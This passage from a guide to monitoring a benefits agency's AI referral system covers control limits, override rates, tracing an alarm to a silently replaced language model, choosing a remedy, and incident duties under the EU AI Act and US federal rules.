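In January, the agency would centre the referral limits on the seasonal rate of 15%. With 500 applications a week and a true rate of 12%, chance alone would push the weekly rate to the 18% suspension limit less than once in 100 years. If the true rate jumped to 18%, the weekly rate would cross the limit in about half of all weeks.

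Each owner should be a person with a deputy, because a team inbox can leave everyone assuming that someone else has looked. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, one physician described putting a tool into use and checking its overall performance "at some time point down the road". Keyes and colleagues also mention that monitoring is difficult in organisations with conflicting priorities and definitions of success. The head of operations should therefore not be judged on how many cases the system handles. They also need the authority to suspend it before anyone has proved a fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists suspending use pending further investigation as a possible intervention.

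The agency should set the conditions for switching the system back on before it switches the system off. A separate Basel test measures how well a trading desk's model tracks the desk's profits and losses. A desk that falls into the red zone can't use the model again until it has returned to green and has met the limit on exceptions for the past 12 months. The agency might require four weeks of normal results in a silent run.

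Missing figures need a rule as well. The Basel Committee counts a day with no usable figure as an exception, and HQIP treats a hospital that submits no data as an alarm. At the agency, a missing monthly figure should go straight to the investigate level, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid an alarm would be to send nothing.

### Events that need no statistics

If the documentation rules out an output, its expected rate is zero, so a single case is enough for an alarm. If the agency's system rejects an application, for example, the IT lead should stop further rejections the same day and look for other affected applicants, without waiting to see whether the monthly rate is significant.

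*Policy Cards* (2025) gives the example of a system that sorts patients by urgency. The system fails automatically if it issues a diagnosis or prescription on its own, or sorts a patient without recorded vital signs, and staff then carry out a plan to withdraw it. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for coordinating care, checks single events as they arrive, such as a failed delivery or a missing acknowledgement, and aims to reduce the system's autonomy within seconds. It uses CUSUM for gradual changes that emerge only across many patients, such as disparities between groups.

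This list should stay short. A single wrong referral does not belong on it, because the agency expects 90 a month.

### A lower limit on disagreement

A fall in overrides needs its own limit because it looks like good news, whereas most operators would notice if caseworkers started rejecting half the referrals. With a baseline of 20% and 240 referrals, three standard errors below the baseline is 12.3%, or 29 overrides. The earlier fall from 48 overrides to 27 would therefore trigger an investigation in its first month. The senior caseworker would then use blind assessments and the results of checks to find the cause. Suspending the system would be premature because its outputs may not have changed.

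The overall override rate can hide differences between people. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) recommends comparing overrides by seniority and role, because a senior specialist who rejects most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them may have different problems. But individual rates are noisy. If ten caseworkers each handle 24 referrals a month and normally override 20% of them, at least one will have a month with no overrides about once every 21 months by chance. Two such months in a row for the same caseworker would be much stronger evidence of a real change.

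### Gaming and inattention

Fixed thresholds can encourage people to adjust the measured rate without fixing the system. If the agency's staff or the provider want to avoid an investigation, they can raise the cut-off slightly whenever the referral rate approaches 14.2%. Someone who kept the rate at 14.1% every month would never trigger the control chart, but would trigger the CUSUM chart in the third month. Holding the rate at exactly 12% would trigger neither chart. To detect that, the agency needs the logged cut-offs and scores, along with checks on randomly selected cases that nobody can predict. If managers turn a minimum override rate into a personal quota, caseworkers can meet it by rejecting a few good referrals.

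Managers could still game a system that relied on judgement alone. A manager who does not want to find a fault can call a bad month unusual, and without a written limit nobody can show that the manager ignored a warning. HQIP makes alarms harder to ignore by publishing the hospital's response, or reporting that it did not respond. The benefits agency could likewise publish its alarms and the decisions that followed.

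Inattention is a better-documented problem. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which doctors overrode 49–96% of drug safety alerts, and others in which 86–99% of alerts from clinical monitoring systems were false. The paper treats the override rates as a rough measure of false alerts, although the two can differ widely. In its own test on past records, 25% of the weaker alerts and 66% of the stronger ones were correct. This supports sending weak signals to one analyst and interrupting senior staff only for strong ones.

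The agency can also set limits based on how many alarms its staff have time to investigate. If the senior caseworker has time for four investigations a year, the limits across all the series should produce fewer than four false alarms a year, to leave time for real ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* similarly recommends defining how many false positives and false negatives an operator will tolerate. Each year, the agency should count how many alarms led to a confirmed cause, how many did not, and how many faults it discovered another way. If most investigations find nothing, it can raise the limits or drop some series. If complaints from applicants keep revealing faults before the charts do, it should lower the limits or measure something else.

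## Tracing an alarm to its cause and acting on it

When an alarm goes off, the benefits agency has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. It has six places to look, and the order in which it checks them matters.

| Check | What the agency looks at | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Counting | Duplicate referrals, missing applications, a changed definition | 1 hour |
| 2. Data feeds and codes | Empty fields, new codes, changed units | 3 hours |
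| 3. Version and cut-off | Logged versions, cut-offs and scores, and a rerun of the reference set | 4 hours |
| 4. Case mix | Referral rates by type of application, standardised to the baseline | 8 hours |
| 5. Policy and staffing | New rules, instructions, teams and habits | 16 hours |
| 6. Link between case and correct answer | Full checks and blind judgements of recent applications | 80 hours |

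The times are invented, but the early checks are quick because they mostly use existing logs, while the last one needs weeks of caseworkers' time. If all six causes were equally likely and each check always detected its own cause, the agency would spend an average of 29 hours checking in this order and 102 hours in reverse.

It makes sense for the agency to check the counts and the data first, because the later checks depend on them. If the field for employment type has broken, for example, the case mix will appear to have changed when it hasn't. To keep the average search short, the agency should then move to the check with the highest probability of finding the cause per hour of work. If a local factory has just closed, that might be the check on case mix.

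### One alarm from start to finish

In one month, the system refers 360 of 2,000 applications, or 18% instead of 12%. The first three weeks have 88, 89 and 87 referrals, just below the suspension limit of 90 out of 500. The fourth has 96, so the head of operations has one working day to decide whether to suspend the system.

Blind disagreement has also risen, entirely because the number of applications that only the system would refer increased from 90 to 200. The caseworkers would still refer as many as before, so either the system has changed or the applications contain a new kind of error that caseworkers overlook.

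The data analyst starts with the counts. The 360 referrals belong to 360 different applications, and no applications are missing from the total. The data feed looks normal, with no more empty fields than last month and no unfamiliar codes. The logs record version 3.2 and a cut-off of 70 throughout. All 360 applications scored 70 or more, so the scores have risen.

The analyst then reruns the reference set of 500 past applications. The system referred 60 of them at launch and now refers 90, having added 32 and dropped 2. Two runs on the same day differ on only four applications, so random variation between runs cannot explain the 34 changes.

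*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, defines a measure for this comparison, the probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

Here D is 34 / 500 = 6.8%. A value above zero gives the analyst a list of cases to read, but it does not prove a fault, since an update can improve outcomes.

The referral rate for the stored applications has risen by six percentage points, as much as the live rate. These applications are the same as at launch, so the cause must lie in the software. With only 500 applications, the estimate could be off by about two points, so a smaller second cause is still possible. If the rate had risen only to 14%, most of the live increase would remain unexplained and the search should continue.

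Of the 32 newly referred applicants, 28 are paid weekly. The system now reads a week's pay as a month's, so their payslips seem to conflict with the income on their forms. When the agency asks, the provider explains that version 3.2 sends payslips to a language model run by another company. That company replaced the model at the start of the month, but the provider's version number stayed the same.

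The rerun revealed this only because the agency had stored the payslips themselves. If it had stored just the income figures the system extracted from them at launch, the rerun would have bypassed the language model and shown no change.

If the rerun had matched the launch results, the analyst would have checked the case mix next, and then a dated list of changes in rules and staff. As a last resort, the analyst would have run full checks on a sample of the 200 disputed referrals.

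### When a supplier updates its model

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to language models disclose about changes to those models. All nine offer versioned model names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version. Only two publish a list of the versions that their general names currently point to. DeepSeek kept the general name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Eight of the nine publish release notes, but fewer than half document changes in the behaviour of existing models. One researcher did all the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence.

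The configuration behind a fixed model version may still change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied a label that OpenAI attaches to responses to identify the configuration behind them. From 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they concluded that none of the names, including the dated ones, referred to a stable enough configuration.

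However, a new configuration does not necessarily produce different answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored the models' outputs instead. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to models at 189 access points from ten companies and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words (or parts of words) of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, but none at OpenAI's 19 access points.

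That works out at 0.86 changes per access point per year. At this rate, an agency that relied on one model would have about a 58% chance of at least one change in a year, although the companies' rates ranged from zero to 2.2. The researchers could not confirm any of the changes. They report that two companies declined to give details and two did not reply. They counted only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller changes.

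Their test costs about $0.14 a year per model, but it needs access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable access points on one large marketplace provided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for inputs on which even a tiny change in the model can change the answer, much as the agency's reference set includes applications close to the cut-off. The provider would normally have to run either test, because the agency has no direct access to the language model. Neither test can show whether a change affects referrals, so the agency would still need its reference set.

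Language models can also give different answers to the same request when nobody has changed anything. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. But Chauvin and colleagues explain that the word probabilities also vary with the hardware and the other requests the computer is processing at the same time. Turning off the random choice therefore does not guarantee identical answers. The agency should run its reference set several times at launch and again after an update. If the system referred an application in five of ten runs before the update and six of ten after it, that is not clear evidence of a change, but a move from zero to ten is.

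*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers test a new model before adopting it, as they would any other software update. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. That drop is a good reason to test updates. The paper also presents it as evidence of silent updates, saying it happened "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions, so it isn't an example of a silent update.

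A deployer can test an update in advance only if the old version remains available. The agency's contract should therefore require the provider to use a fixed version of the language model, announce any replacement and let the agency run its reference set on both versions. The contract should also cover changes to the instructions and filters around the model, which Abraham and Bucknall want suppliers to disclose. The provider should check its contract with the supplier, since six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

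### When acting on a recommendation changes the result

Sometimes a system appears to have become less accurate because people are acting on its recommendations. Suppose the agency starts texting everyone the system refers, asking them to look for missing documents. Of the 240 applications referred each month, 150 contain an error, and the texts lead 80 of those applicants to correct it before a caseworker checks. Caseworkers find errors in only the remaining 70, so the share of correct referrals seems to fall from 62.5% to 29%, although the system is as accurate as before.

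Researchers call this effect performativity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) analyzes it in terms of cause and effect. The agency can avoid most of the problem by judging each application as it stood when the system ran.

Hospital staff often have to act on a model's prediction before the outcome happens, and treatment can change that outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop a complication without treatment. If preventive treatment protects half of the 40, only 20 patients develop the complication, and the share of flags that appear correct falls from 40% to 20%. If staff later stop acting on the flags, the share returns to 40%, so the model appears to improve even though patients no longer benefit from it.

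*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) addresses this medical version of the problem. Evaluating the model only on untreated patients would still make it look worse than it is, because doctors are more likely to leave a flagged patient untreated if the patient seems well. The hospital could compare patients whose records suggest similar risks, but the records may leave out what the doctors noticed.

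Where it is ethical, hiding the model's output for a small random group of patients would give a fairer comparison, although doctors would still treat some of them on their own judgement. At the least, an operator should chart how often staff act on the recommendations. If accuracy falls just as staff begin to act on more of them, the operator should consider whether those actions changed the outcomes (performativity) before concluding that the relationship between cases and correct answers has changed.

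### Choosing a remedy

| Action | When it fits | At the benefits agency | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the system | The cause is clear and someone has tested the fix | Restore the old language model | A rushed fix can introduce another fault |
| Restrict its use | The fault affects only cases that staff can identify | Ignore referrals of applicants paid weekly | The fault may reach further than it seems |
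| Return to manual decisions | The outputs are unreliable but the work must go on | Caseworkers choose which applications to check | Slower, and people have their own errors and biases |
| Suspend the system | Serious harm is possible, or the cause is unknown | Switch off all referrals | Errors go through unless a manual process is ready |
| Review past cases | The fault may have affected decisions | Rerun the month's applications | Takes staff away from new applications |

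An agency will often need several of these at once. If it switches off the system, for example, it needs another way to choose applications for checks. If it checked 240 at random, it would find about 24 with an error instead of 150. Caseworkers would choose much better than chance, but they would have to read all 2,000 applications closely. They would also need to be in practice, and blind assessments provide that practice, which is a reason to continue them even when the system seems to work well.

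In the example, the agency knows the cause within a working day. The head of operations suspends the system, and caseworkers choose which applications to check. The agency could instead have restricted the system by ignoring referrals of people paid weekly, but four of the 32 new referrals do not fit that pattern, and nobody knows what else the new model misreads. The agency switches the system back on only after the provider has restored the old model, the system gives the same results on the reference set as at launch, and a four-week silent run has shown nothing unusual.

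Restoring the old model does not help the people the fault has already affected, so the agency reruns the month's 2,000 applications through the old model and finds 128 that only the new model referred. Caseworkers start with the applicants in this group whose payments were late or reduced. The rerun also finds eight applications that only the old model refers. These need checking too, because some may have led to a wrong payment that nobody has complained about.

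### Duties under the EU AI Act

Some of these actions will become legal duties in the EU for high-risk systems, probably including the agency's. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*), deployers must monitor a system on the basis of its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the system, even if they have not found the cause.

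Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short to compare one January with the next, so the agency should keep its monthly totals longer.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could include the language model that reads the payslips. They must set this out in a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

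Serious incidents have their own deadlines, listed in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73*. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a likely link to the system, and at the latest:

- 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of it, in most cases
- 10 days after, if someone has died
- 2 days after, for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

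If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets as within 24 hours. Under the draft, if the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take over the provider's reporting duties.

Having a caseworker make the final decision would not exempt the agency's system, because the draft counts indirect harm, such as a lender refusing a loan after a credit-scoring system wrongly marks the applicant as unreliable. However, the draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to significant, large-scale interference. The 128 extra checks would probably not qualify if they caused only short delays. They might qualify if most of the people paid weekly belonged to one ethnic group and many of them lost benefits.

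After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before making changes that could affect the investigation, which can delay repairs. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, so restoring the old language model could count as one. Suspending the system stops the harm without altering anything. The agency should save the model's outputs on the reference set before anyone replaces it.

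### When the duties begin

Official pages give different dates for when the high-risk rules apply, partly because the European Union changed the dates in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Under the amended Article 113, the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers, including Article 26, apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

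Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reporting too. This reading is more sensible than that of the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation page for the draft guidance on incidents, which still gives August 2026. That was the Act's general starting date, and the amendment did not postpone the chapter containing the two articles.

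If the agency's system was in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only once its design changed significantly. But because a public authority uses it, the provider and the agency must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether replacing the language model would count as a significant change. Abraham and Bucknall note that regulations rarely tie such terms to a measurable change in behaviour.

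The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of these duties begins. The guidance will include an optional template for providers. The Commission also promises further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). An operator that waits for all these documents will have little time to collect a baseline.

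### US federal rules

US federal policy places more of the responsibility on the agency that uses a system. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. A system is high-impact if its outputs are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum requirements, unless the agency grants a waiver. The memorandum does not apply to private companies or state benefits agencies.

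For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration regulates the manufacturer rather than the hospital. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift. The request created no new duties.

### Who can see the drift

Neither the agency nor the provider has all the data needed to trace a fault.

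| Information | Agency | Provider | Language model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides and results of checks | Yes | Only if the agency shares them | No |
| Local changes in applicants, rules and staff | Yes | Only if the agency shares them | No |
| Validation data and the system's code | No | Yes | No |
| Outputs at other agencies | No | If it hosts the system or they share them | No |
| Changes to the language model | No | If the supplier announces them | Yes |

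The agency can therefore notice drift that the provider cannot. Suppose the provider serves 20 agencies of equal size, and only this one has many applicants who are paid weekly. If its referral rate rises from 12% to 18% while the others stay at 12%, the average across all 20 rises only to 12.3%. Even if the provider noticed the local rise, it would need the results of the caseworkers' checks to tell whether the extra referrals were wrong.

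The provider is better placed than any single agency to trace a fault that affects them all. If referrals jumped at all 20 agencies on the same day, the provider would immediately suspect an update, while each agency might spend days looking for a local cause.

Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so the agency and the provider should agree in their contract on what to share. A monthly table of referrals and check results by version and type of application would cover most needs without identifying anyone. To get a fault repaired, the agency may also have to send the provider a few of the affected applications, with personal details removed. It should choose these from live cases, not from the reference set.
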